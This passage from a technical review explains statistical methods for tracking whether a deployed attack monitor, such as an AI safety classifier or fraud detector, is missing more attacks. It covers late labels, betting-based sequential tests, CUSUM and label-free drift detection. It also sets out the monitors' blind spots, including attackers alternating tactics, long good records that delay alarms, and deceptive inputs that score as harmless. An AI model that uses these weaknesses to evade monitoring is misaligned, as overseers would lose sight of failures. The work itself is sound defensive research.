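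The case for separating the labels is at least as strong for measurement. Suppose investigators checked 900 alerts last week and confirmed 450 frauds, and victims have reported the 30 missed frauds from the first table. Pooling these labels gives a detection rate of 450/480, or 94%. Using the estimated total of 150 misses instead lowers the rate to 450/600, or 75%. If missed frauds are being reported half as fast as usual, the rate is 450/750, or 60%.

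The delay pattern has to be estimated from missed frauds alone, because investigators label caught frauds much sooner. Of that week's estimated 600 frauds, 480 (80%) already have labels, but the share is that high only because the caught ones were labeled so quickly. A developer who divided the 30 reports of missed frauds by 80% would estimate only 38 misses and overstate the detection rate at 92%.

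A developer should therefore report the investigators' result (900 alerts checked, 50% of them right) separately from the victims' (30 misses reported, about 150 expected), and combine them only after scaling the reported misses up to the expected total. Investigators who find fraud on a card usually check its other recent payments too, so they find some missed frauds before the victim does. These misses need a separate count, because their timing depends on the alerts and not on the victims. Frauds that no victim ever reports appear in none of these counts. Only an audit sample can show how many there are, because nowcasting estimates only the complaints that will eventually arrive.

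### Experiments with late labels

Late labels make measurements of a monitor's performance older, and they can also make the monitor itself worse because it learns from old examples. Experiments often combine the two effects. Prati and de Faria report that Parreira and Prati (2026) tested eleven datasets at seven levels of delay and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew. This result doesn't show how much of the drop came from a worse model and how much from a worse measurement.

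Delay does not always bias a detection rate. In one simulated run by Prati and de Faria, labels took 60 steps to arrive for attacks and 5 for harmless cases, and the detection rate among labelled cases was 86% when the true rate was 71%. They attributed the gap to an excess of labelled cases from the class that is confirmed first. But a detection rate is calculated among attacks only, so a delay that is the same for every attack should make the rate out of date but not otherwise biased. Across 200 runs of a similar simulation with the same delays, their average error was only 0.3 points, which supports this reading. Filling in the missing labels with the model's adjusted scores increased the error, overstating the rate by 5.5 points. The large errors in that simulation came from selective labels rather than delay.

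If labels take longer to arrive than the window lasts, such an estimate consists entirely of the model's own adjusted scores. Prati and de Faria's estimate was still within 1 point in that situation, but their simulation had no attackers trying to lower the scores.

A monitor that waits for a batch of labels can do better than one that learns from each label as it arrives. Amekoe and colleagues compared the two approaches on the bank-transfer data described earlier. An adaptive random forest could learn from each fraud as soon as it surfaced, while XGBoost had to wait for a full month of labels. The best version of XGBoost did better in all eight months of the test.

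This does not show that waiting is harmless, because the two methods differ in much more than timing. On five artificial data streams with no delay, XGBoost already had the higher average AUROC, 0.928 against 0.910. With delays averaging up to 70,000 cases, the best batch method still matched or beat the best instance-by-instance method. The experiment shows that updating quickly is not enough to make up for a weaker learner, especially when only one case in a thousand is a fraud. In *The Window Dilemma* (2026), which used eleven real or partly real data streams, adaptive forests also lost some effectiveness when their labels arrived late.

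Delayed labels can even reverse which method is better. Ceschin and colleagues simulated a malware detector on Android apps, with and without ADWIN, a drift detector that discards older data when recent results differ from earlier ones. With instant labels, ADWIN improved detection a lot. With labels only one day late, the model without ADWIN did better overall, and the precision of the model with ADWIN fell to half its original level. The researchers attribute this to the model relearning from labels that are already out of date by the time the drift detector reacts. The result comes from one dataset and one drift detector, but a day is a short delay for malware, whose labels can take weeks to settle.

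Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, also found ADWIN unreliable with late labels. On an artificial stream of 4,000 cases, it performed well only when experts labelled more than a quarter of the cases and the typical delay was under 200 cases. Otherwise it missed the change or detected it after the classifier had recovered.

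The harm from delayed labels depends on how fast the data are changing. In *When Does Oversampling Help?*, Awad and Sengar (2026) ran 15 classifiers on six artificial and six real data streams. They scored each unlabelled case once, then again after 100 more labels had arrived. Rescoring recovered accuracy lost to the delay on changing streams but made no difference on stable ones. A developer could rescore stored traffic with an updated monitor to find attacks the earlier version had missed. This would improve the count of past misses, but those attacks would already have succeeded. The methods that gave the best value on artificial streams were not the best on real ones, so a developer should test any correction for delay on their own traffic.

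### What to publish with an interim figure

Developers should report an interim detection rate with the share of expected labels that have arrived, the assumptions about delays used to estimate that share, and what the rate would be if delays had doubled. For the example above, a developer could write: "Last week's detection rate was about 75% (69% to 80% allowing for sampling error). About 20% of the expected reports of missed fraud have arrived, based on reporting delays for frauds missed in the previous three weeks and assuming no reports arrive after four weeks. If reports now take twice as long, the detection rate is 60%."

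The developer should keep publishing the doubled-delay estimate after the labels seem complete. Sampling error soon shrinks as more reports arrive, but if delays were twice as long as those in the first table, there would be at least twice as many misses as the basic estimate at every point in the first four weeks. The two estimates agree only after eight weeks, and only if the developer is still counting reports then.

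## Can a monitor be tested continuously without multiplying false alarms?

A developer who updates the detection rate every day will also want to check every day whether the monitor has got worse. The obvious method is a significance test, in which the developer assumes that the miss rate is an acceptable 5% and raises an alarm if the attacks labelled so far include more misses than that rate would produce by chance one time in twenty. A false alarm sends engineers looking for a weakness in the monitor that isn't there. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but repeating the test daily makes at least one false alarm much more likely.

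### Why daily checks inflate the error rate

The measured miss rate fluctuates around the true one as labels come in, so each extra check is another chance to raise a false alarm when the measured rate happens to be high. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives figures that Armitage and colleagues published in 1969 for a 5% test repeated as equal batches of data arrive. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14.2% after 5 checks, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. It keeps rising, but more slowly, because successive checks share most of their data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on testing changes to websites, notes that a tester who stops at the first significant result and has no limit on the amount of data is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

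Testing only the most recent attacks causes even more false alarms, because the checks share less data. If a developer tested each day's attacks separately, with a 5% false alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect for AI models that grade other models' answers. A rolling test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams in one dataset and 67% in the other.

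Medical researchers keep repeated checks from multiplying false alarms by fixing the number of checks in advance and making each one stricter. For ten checks, a threshold of 1.07% instead of 5% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. A monitor has no planned last check, so its developer would have to divide the 5% among an unlimited number of checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried this for confidence limits on an average. When they halved the share at every check, the limits stopped tightening as data accumulated. A more gradual division worked better, but the limits were still looser than those from a method based on betting.

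### Wald's test as a series of bets

That method grew out of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The test compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the data under the second by its probability under the first. Suppose the first hypothesis is a 5% miss rate and the second is a 20% miss rate. Each miss multiplies the ratio by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each catch multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.842.

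Wald's original test ends when the monitor either passes or fails. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of passing a monitor with a 20% miss rate, the monitor fails when the ratio reaches 18 and passes when it falls to 0.105. Fourteen catches in a row would be enough to pass. Stopping at a pass suits a batch of goods that won't change after inspection, but attackers may change their methods the next day, so a developer who tests continuously drops the lower limit and keeps testing.

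Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe the ratio as the wealth of a bettor. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the miss rate is at most 5%. Before each label arrives, the bettor stakes 15.8% of the current wealth on a miss, at odds of 19 to 1, which are fair odds for an event with a probability of 5%. A catch loses the stake and leaves 84.2% of the wealth. A miss brings the wealth to four times what it was. If the miss rate really is 5%, the average multiplier is

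0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1,

so the bettor neither gains nor loses on average. If the miss rate is lower, the bettor loses on average. Wealth that grows large is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, states how strong that evidence is. If the hypothesis is true, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching 20. If the chance of getting there were more than 5%, the bettor would end with more than 20 × 5% = 1 on average, which is impossible because the bettor started with 1 and no bet was favourable. An alarm set to go off at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off for a sound monitor, whether the developer checks once a year or after every label. In this example the probability is about 3%, because wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

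An e-process is any running score that is never negative and whose expected value, if the hypothesis is true, is at most 1 whenever the developer chooses to stop. Some hypotheses allow so many possibilities that no single bet is fair under all of them. The bettor can then play a separate game against each possibility and report the smallest resulting fortune. One game is enough to test the hypothesis that the miss rate is at most 5%, because a bet that is fair at 5% is unfavourable at every lower rate.

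### How long the alarm takes

A developer can apply the rule in the example from a short list of thresholds. The alarm sounds if the monitor misses 3 of the first 9 labelled attacks, 4 of the first 18, 5 of the first 27, 6 of the first 36, and so on.

Wealth grows by multiplication, so its logarithm is easiest to follow. If the true miss rate is 20%, the logarithm grows on average by 0.2 × ln 4 + 0.8 × ln 0.842 = 0.14 per attack. The alarm sounds when it reaches ln 20 = 3.0, which takes about 3.0 / 0.14 = 21 labelled attacks on average by Wald's approximation. The approximation ignores how far wealth overshoots 20, and including this raises the average to about 26. The alarm sounds within 18 attacks about half the time, but takes more than 55 attacks 8% of the time.

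The earlier 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points took 138 labelled attacks. The bet needs far fewer because distinguishing a 5% miss rate from a 20% one is easier than estimating the rate. A developer with 20 labels a day would usually have an answer within two days, and one with 2 labels a day in about two weeks.

The speed depends on choosing the right alternative miss rate for the bet. Ramdas and colleagues explain that if the true rate is 20%, no other bet makes the logarithm of wealth grow faster. But with this bet, the logarithm grows on average only if the true rate is above about 11%. At 10%, twice the permitted rate, it falls slightly with each attack on average, and there is roughly a 40% chance that the alarm never sounds.

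The remedy is to split the money, for example by betting half on a miss rate of 10% and half on 20%, and add the two fortunes together. By Wald's approximation, a rate of 10% then takes about 180 attacks to detect, and a rate of 20% takes about 26 instead of 21. Bettors can also adjust the stake as they go, based on the miss rate they estimate from the results so far. Any such strategy keeps the limit on false alarms as long as the bettor sets each stake before seeing the next label and never borrows. The bettor must also never stake everything, because losing it all would make recovery impossible, however many misses follow.

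### Why the limit holds when attackers adapt

Ordinary significance tests usually assume that attacks are independent and come from one unchanging population, but Ville's inequality holds without either assumption. Let *q* be the probability that the next labelled attack is a miss, given everything that has happened so far. The expected multiplier is 0.842 + 3.158*q*, which is at most 1 whenever *q* is at most 5%. Attackers may study the monitor, copy one another, change methods every hour, or watch the bettor's wealth, and the chance of a false alarm still stays below 5% as long as *q* never exceeds 5%. If *q* does exceed 5%, the hypothesis is false and an alarm is justified.

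This is a large advantage over methods that need a stable population, but it depends on sampling attacks fairly for labelling. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of plain attacks and 41% of disguised ones, and one attack in ten is disguised. The overall miss rate is then 5%. If the developer draws attacks at random for labelling, each has a 5% chance of being a miss. But if reviewers start with the disguised attacks, *q* is 41%, and the alarm will probably sound even though the overall rate is acceptable.

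The opposite error is more likely in practice, because labels for missed attacks tend to arrive late. In the earlier fraud example, a developer who fed labels to the test as they arrived would count 30 misses against 450 catches, a miss rate of 6% when the real rate was 25%. At 6%, the bettor's wealth tends to shrink. To avoid this, the developer has to fix a random order for the attacks beforehand and wait for each label in turn, which can mean waiting weeks for a single complaint.

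The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. Many crude attempts that the monitor catches will reduce the bettor's wealth because they lower the overall miss rate, even though the successful attacks are just as harmful. Separate bets on each kind of attack would help, if the developer can tell the kinds apart.

The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the monitor is sound either. To test that, the developer can reverse the bet and take as the hypothesis that the miss rate is at least 20%. Each catch then multiplies wealth by 1.19 and each miss multiplies it by 0.25. At a true miss rate of 5%, wealth reaches 20 after about 32 attacks on average. This is good evidence that the miss rate is below 20% if the rate is constant. If attackers adapt, it is evidence only that the miss probability was below 20% at some point, because the hypothesis was that it was always at least 20%. Similarly,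 the original alarm shows that the monitor was missing too many attacks at some time, not that it still is. This matters less for an alarm, because a developer can investigate a past failure, but evidence that a monitor used to work isn't enough to release a model safely.

### A good record slows the alarm

Suppose the monitor misses 5 of its first 100 labelled attacks, exactly the permitted rate. The bettor's wealth is now 4⁵ × 0.842⁹⁵, or about 1/12,000. Attackers then find a weakness, and the miss rate rises to 20%. The bettor has to win back the earlier losses before making a profit, so the alarm sounds after about 89 more attacks, compared with 21 if the attackers had found the weakness at the start. After 1,000 attacks at the permitted rate, it would take about 690 more, or five weeks at 20 labels a day.

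The test therefore reacts most slowly for the monitors that have worked longest, which their developers probably trust most. Detectors that restart after good periods avoid this delay, but they no longer limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

Using only the latest attacks has a similar drawback. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored the scores of AI safety classifiers over a sliding window. A sliding window lacks the kind of guarantee that Ville's inequality gives, so Leong set the alarm threshold by running the detector on streams without any shift. On more varied traffic, the false-alarm rate rose to 5.4 times its previous level until Leong recalibrated on representative data. The method is fast because it needs no labels, but it detects only changes in the scores and can't show whether the classifier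 is missing more attacks.

### Confidence sequences and the average so far

Developers usually want an estimate as well as an alarm. A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one after each new label, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

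*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs a confidence sequence by running a separate betting game against every possible value of the rate, from 0 to 100%. At any moment, the interval contains the values against which the bettor's wealth has not yet reached 20 times its starting amount. The bettor makes no profit on average in the game against the true value, so by Ville's inequality the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping out of the interval.

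This construction assumes that the miss probability given the past stays the same throughout, which is what attackers try to prevent. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, dropped that assumption. Their sequences need neither independent cases nor a constant rate. What they estimate is the average of the miss probabilities over all the labelled attacks so far. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, their simplest formula becomes

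observed rate ± 0.85 √[(ln ln(2*t*) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α))/*t*],

where *t* is the number of labelled attacks. With α = 5% and 1,000 attacks, the margin is 6.5 points. An ordinary interval has a margin of 3.1 points at worst, so permission to look at any time roughly doubles the width. Other versions adapt to the variance and are much narrower when the miss rate is low. Howard and colleagues recommend one of those in practice.

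The bigger problem is that the average may be of little use. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of 1,000 labelled attacks, and then a new bypass raises the miss rate to 50%. After 20 more attacks, the average since the start is only 5.9%. A confidence sequence may correctly cover that average while the monitor misses half of all attacks. Estimating the current rate requires assuming how fast it can change, such as the 2 percentage points a day in the earlier calculation.

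### Tracking whether a deployed model has become worse

A fixed limit such as 5% suits a developer who knows what miss rate is tolerable. Others want to know whether the monitor has got worse since they tested it, and the original rate is itself an estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas combine two confidence limits to handle this. From labelled test data collected before deployment, the developer calculates an upper limit on the model's original error rate. After deployment, the developer updates a lower limit on the average error rate so far, using a confidence sequence. The alarm sounds when

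lower limit now > upper limit at the start + tolerance.

If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The tolerance is how much deterioration the developer is willing to ignore. Many shifts in the data do no harm, and an alarm for each would waste people's time. In one of the paper's experiments, a classifier trained on clean images of handwritten digits received images with several kinds of distortion. Only moving the digits out of place was consistently harmful enough to trigger the alarm, although people would find that distortion the easiest to ignore.

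In a simulation with 1,000 test examples, the allowance for uncertainty about the original error rate was about 2.5 points and the tolerance was 5 points, so the lower limit had to rise about 7.5 points above the measured original rate to trigger an alarm. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by labelling more cases before launch, when there is still time.

In another simulation, the data grew harder every 200 cases, and the method consistently detected the harmful increase. Podkopaev and Ramdas let the data change over time but assume that the cases are independent, an assumption that adaptive attackers violate. The assumption can probably be relaxed, because the confidence sequence they use for drifting data comes from Howard and colleagues, whose result allows for dependence. A more serious problem is that the alarm again depends on the average so far, so a long good record can hide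 a recent failure. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to detect harmful shifts sooner by using the mixture of machine and human labels described earlier, but it tests the same kind of average and should have the same weakness.

*Who Drifted* provides some evidence that these methods work outside simulations of simple statistics, though nobody in its experiment was trying to avoid detection. Its e-process kept false alarms at the guaranteed level without any calibration data, and detected every drift that could be detected with the trusted labels it had. A conventional detector calibrated to the same false-alarm rate missed a subtle drift in which the AI judge had become more lenient.

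### Adjusting the threshold after every error

A developer can also use each label to correct the monitor instead of testing it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method that does this for prediction intervals, such as a range that should contain tomorrow's stock-market volatility 90% of the time. The method widens the next intervals when one misses the true value and narrows them slightly when one contains it.

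The same rule can control a monitor that scores each case from 0 to 1 and flags everything above a threshold. After each labelled attack,

new threshold = old threshold + *η*(α − *miss*),

where α is the target miss rate, *miss* is 1 for a missed attack and 0 for a caught one, and *η* is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.0095 and a catch raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one attack in twenty gets through.

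The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of attacks, including one that an opponent designs with full knowledge of the rule. After *T* labelled attacks, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most (1 + *η*)/(*ηT*), which is 101/*T* here. The proof doesn't use probability. Too many misses lower the threshold until the monitor flags everything and can't miss, while too many catches raise it until attacks get through.

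That proof also shows why the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The guarantee doesn't limit the false-positive rate, and in the worst case the monitor meets its target by blocking all traffic for a while. After 1,000 labelled attacks, the average miss rate could still be 10 percentage points off target. Guaranteeing that it is within 1 point takes 10,000 labelled attacks, or 500 days at 20 labels a day. Starting from the highest threshold, attackers could also succeed about 105 times in a row before the monitor flagged everything. A step size of 0.1 would cut that to about 11, but every miss would then move the threshold by almost a tenth of its range, and harmless users would suffer from the swings.

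Late or selective labels do more damage here than in a test. If a developer gives the rule mostly confirmed catches, the rule will keep raising the threshold, making the monitor more lenient, when the missing labels would have led it to lower the threshold.

Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on the volatility of 12 stocks. Its intervals consistently contained the actual volatility close to 90% of the time, measured over two-year periods. A version that didn't adapt failed badly in several cases, including the shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But a two-year average can hide a bad month, and the test did not involve an attacker changing tactics to defeat the method.

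Later researchers have tried to shorten the periods of high error. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on the error over shorter periods, and its method adapts to the size of the shifts without knowing it in advance. The bounds are looser when the data change more. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises earlier predictions as new data arrive, so its intervals adjust to current conditions sooner. Because it does not change the update rule, it keeps the long-run guarantee, but that guarantee does not cover shorter periods.

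Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, proved a limit on how tightly such a method can control its average error on every possible sequence and still settle down when the data turn out to be stable. A method can do both if its average may differ from the target by an amount that shrinks like 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of attacks. At 10,000 attacks, 1/√*T* is 1 percentage point. The method follows the ordinary estimate from past data and overrides it only when the average is about to leave the permitted range. If that range shrinks any faster, the method has to make corrections even when nothing has changed, because chance alone moves the average by about 1/√*T*. The original rule with a fixed step size is an extreme case, since its threshold never stops moving.

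A developer who wants a steady monitor should therefore not require its average to stay closer to the target than chance would keep it. Gui and colleagues prove steadiness only for stable data. When attackers change their methods, the result covers the average miss rate over the whole period, not the rate on any particular day.

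## How soon can a change in attackers' behaviour be detected?

The betting test is slow to raise the alarm when a monitor starts to fail after working well for a long time. Change-detection methods allow for a change at any moment, so a long good record does not delay the alarm. However, their guarantee about false alarms is weaker. Such a detector will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs indefinitely, and the developer can choose only how often this happens.

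### The CUSUM rule, step by step

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it as a running score with a floor at zero. After each labelled attack, the developer updates the score using the same ratio as in the betting test, the probability of the outcome after the change divided by its probability before:

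new score = max(old score + ln(ratio), 0).

In a running score designed to detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 20%, each miss adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 and each catch subtracts 0.17. One miss offsets about eight catches, so a developer can use whole numbers, adding 8 points for a miss and subtracting 1 for a catch, without letting the score fall below zero.

Suppose the alarm sounds when the score reaches 24. The monitor first catches 30 attacks in a row, but the score stays at 0, so these catches do not delay a later alarm. The monitor then misses one attack (bringing the score to 8), catches five (3), misses one (11), catches two (9), misses one (17), catches four (13), misses one (21), catches one (20) and misses one (28). The alarm sounds on this fifth miss, which is the 17th attack counting from the first miss.

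While the true miss rate is 5%, the score falls by an average of 0.55 points per attack whenever it is above the floor, so it stays near zero. At 20%, it rises by an average of 0.8 points per attack until it reaches the threshold. An older method, the Shewhart chart, judges each new observation or batch separately. This is enough to detect a sudden collapse, but it doesn't combine the evidence from a run of slightly bad days, as CUSUM does.

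### The trade between false alarms and delay

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose average rises slightly after observation 500. CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change with one threshold, but halving that threshold led to a false alarm at observation 112.

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a given run length, developers want the shortest delay, but *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no rule has the shortest average delay for every possible moment of change. In 1971 Lorden therefore compared rules by their worst case, in which the change comes at the least convenient moment after the least helpful data. He found a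 limit that no rule can beat by much when false alarms are very rare, and showed that CUSUM comes close to it:

delay ≈ ln(average run between false alarms) / information per observation.

The information per observation is the average amount that each observation adds to the logarithm of the ratio after the change. It is larger when the old and new miss rates are easier to tell apart. For a rise from 5% to 20%, it is 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.14. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 labelled attacks, the delay is about ln(1,000)/0.14, or 49 labelled attacks. That takes 2.5 days at 20 labels a day and 25 days at 2 a day. Any delay in labelling adds to this, so if labels arrive 14 days late, detection at 20 labels a day takes 16.5 days.

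Because of the logarithm, cutting false alarms from one per 1,000 labelled attacks to one per 10,000 adds only about 16 attacks to the delay. A smaller change in the miss rate takes much longer to detect. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the information per attack falls to about 0.02, a seventh of the previous figure, so the formula's delay is about seven times as long.

The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and at one per 1,000 attacks it overestimates the detection delay. An alarm at 40 points, which corresponds to a ratio of 1,000, takes about 47 attacks to detect the rise to 20%, but its false alarms occur only about once in 18,000 attacks, so the developer can use a lower threshold. The next table gives exact averages for an alarm at 24 points, starting from a score of zero.

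| True miss rate | Labelled attacks until the alarm | Days at 20 labels a day | Days at 2 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (permitted) | 1,080 | 54 | 540 |
| 10% | 120 | 6 | 60 |
| 20% | 27 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.4 | 4 |

A developer with 20 labels a day can therefore expect to notice a serious new weakness within a day or two, if the labels are prompt. With 2 a day, noticing the same weakness takes about two weeks, and many of the attacks described earlier ended sooner than that. As with the betting test, the labelled attacks must also be a fair sample. Otherwise, early catches will keep the score at zero while the monitor fails.

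The false-alarm figure in the first row holds even against attackers who react to the monitor, as long as the monitor never has more than a 5% chance of missing the next labelled attack. Lowering that chance for some attacks can only delay the alarm. The delays in the other rows are less reliable, because attackers can alternate between new methods and old ones that the monitor catches, and each catch takes a point off the score.

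### When the developer doesn't know what the change will look like

*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) cites a 1986 proof by George Moustakides that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, but the proof requires knowing the distribution of the data before and after the change, and developers rarely know either. They may also want to measure something other than a yes-or-no outcome, such as how much dangerous detail an answer gave away, scored from 0 to 1. In that case, a simple calculation like the one for the table won't give the false-alarm rate.

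Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solved the false-alarm half of this problem by building change detectors out of e-processes, the running scores behind the betting tests. In one version, the bettor receives a new unit of money before every observation and stakes it along with everything already in hand:

new wealth = (old wealth + 1) × multiplier.

If nothing has changed, no bet is favourable, so the average wealth can't exceed the number of units received. An alarm set at 1,000 units therefore takes at least 1,000 observations on average to sound falsely. More generally, an e-detector is any non-negative score whose expected value, whenever the developer chooses to stop, is at most the expected number of observations by then. The guarantee does not require independent cases or a particular shape of distribution. Shin and colleagues suggest imagining an adversary who watches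 the data and decides when to make the change. Their limit on false alarms still holds in that case, but their results on how fast the alarm sounds mostly assume that the data after the change are independent of what came before.

The same construction can restore the betting test's lifetime guarantee if the bettor divides a single unit among all possible starting times instead of receiving a full unit each time. With the alarm still set at 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time already passed. Suppose the bettor sets aside 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) for a bet starting at the *n*th labelled attack, so that the amounts add up to 1. After 1,000 attacks at the permitted rate, detecting a rise to 20% would take about 120 more attacks by Wald's approximation, compared with the 690 calculated earlier for the ordinary bet.

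Raising an alarm for every harmless change in the data wastes reviewers' time. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with weighted conformal test martingales. The basic version ranks each new labelled case against earlier ones by how badly the model's prediction fitted it. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so betting on unusually high or low ranks makes no profit on average. The weighted version gives more influence to earlier cases that resemble current traffic. A monitor could then adjust to the start of a school term without an alarm, as long as its errors on students' requests were no worse than expected.

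On three public datasets, covering medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials, the method detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 cases. The betting method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks the error rate directly, took 537 to 803 at the same limit on false alarms. Nobody in these tests was trying to avoid detection. The theory also requires that, before any harmful change, new data do not depend on the order of past observations. Prinster and colleagues omitted this condition from earlier versions and added it in a correction. The condition holds for the ordinary shifts in their experiments, but attackers who respond to the latest result would violate it.

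### Why unlabelled traffic can't reveal every change

Prinster and colleagues also ran a martingale that used only the inputs. When they changed the relation between inputs and labels but left the inputs alone, the main martingale raised an alarm and the input-only one did not. This combination helps with diagnosis because it suggests a change in how the inputs relate to the labels. No method that works without labels can detect such a change if the inputs stay the same.

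A change in attackers' behaviour can change the inputs, which label goes with a given input, or both. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the first virtual drift and the second real drift. Without labels, a developer can detect virtual drift or a mixture of the two, but not real drift alone (*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, 2025).

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests a day for help with testing the security of a network. Last month 10 a day came from criminals, and this month 200 do, because criminals have started copying the wording of professional testers and some of the professionals have gone elsewhere. The number and wording of the requests are the same as before, so anything a computer calculates from them has the same distribution as before, however sophisticated the method. Only information from outside the requests, such as who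 sent them or what happened afterwards, can reveal the change.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, confirmed this on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. The test tracked four signals, including the distribution of the model's scores and its apparent confidence. Changing the borrowers' recorded features moved the signals, but changing only which loans counted as bad left all four exactly the same in every period. None of the signals used the labels, so this result was inevitable and is more a check on the software than a discovery. A companion test on card-fraud data showed the same pattern. The blind spot lasts until the labels arrive, which Solozobov estimates takes 30 to 180 days for fraud and one to three years for consumer credit.

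Tests also often detect changes that don't matter. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for changed data gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered in practice. An alarm raised without labels is therefore best treated as a reason to collect labels.

### Watching the monitor's own scores

Many changes alter the inputs, and a detector that needs no labels can detect those within minutes. Leong ran the largest test of this on AI safety classifiers, with 800 runs covering every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of changed prompts, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. The detector compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores, depending on the window length, with its scores at the start. It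 raised an alarm if the largest gap between the two distributions exceeded a threshold.

The alarm eventually sounded in all 800 runs. Leong counted 86.8% as valid detections and excluded the rest, in which the alarm sounded before the change or also sounded on a matching stream with no change. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. A large chatbot receives that many prompts in a fraction of a second, whereas a method that needs labels takes days to detect a change.

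The speed depends on how extreme the change was. Traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful all at once, and Leong warns that the test measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. In a simulation with weaker changes, the same detector was reliable only once harmful prompts made up 20% of traffic. A CUSUM on the scores was reliable at 4%, after about 930 prompts. Even 4% is 4,000 times the prevalence of 1 in 100,000 used in the worked example. A new attack at that prevalence would be undetectable in the scores of all traffic combined, although a developer could improve the odds of detecting it by monitoring only the most suspicious requests.

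Ordinary variety in traffic also sets off the detector. The 5.4-fold rise in false alarms mentioned earlier, from 4.3% to 23.4%, came from adding code, creative writing and long conversations to the harmless prompts. Recalibrating brought the rate down to 2.6%. On the mixed traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms on every stream in one run and was almost unaffected in another. Leong drew no conclusion from these contradictory results.

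This method has the most trouble detecting successful attacks, because inputs that the classifier wrongly rates as safe get scores like those of harmless requests. Leong tested 22 such inputs, and the detector monitoring the classifier they deceived missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect given the method's design.

### Estimating errors from inside the classifier

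Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tried to extract more information from unlabelled traffic by using the classifier's internal activity as well as its score. They trained small statistical models, called probes, to estimate the probability that each verdict was wrong under the developer's policy. They used separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, because a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing something harmful. A CUSUM then counted how often verdicts looked doubtful based on these estimates, separately for each type of verdict. Training the probes requires labelled examples, but running the CUSUM does not.

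Their simulation began with 2,000 ordinary items. Items from a category of harm that the probes had never seen then made up a slowly growing share of traffic, reaching 30% after another 19,000 items. The alarm sounded in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. On that schedule, the median alarm came about 7,300 items after the campaign began, and roughly 420 of those items belonged to the new category. This is quick compared with waiting for fraud reports, but would be far too slow for a monitor that must not miss even one catastrophic request.

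The alarm also sounded on 14 of 90 streams with no campaign. A simpler detector that compared distributions of scores, much like Leong's, also caught all 100 campaigns. It was a little later, at a median share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms on the 90 clean streams. The case for using the probes as a detector is therefore weak. Their main advantage is that developers can also use them to correct verdicts and can retrain them after an alarm. Retraining took a median of 600 labels per campaign and in most cases restored the system to its earlier standard.

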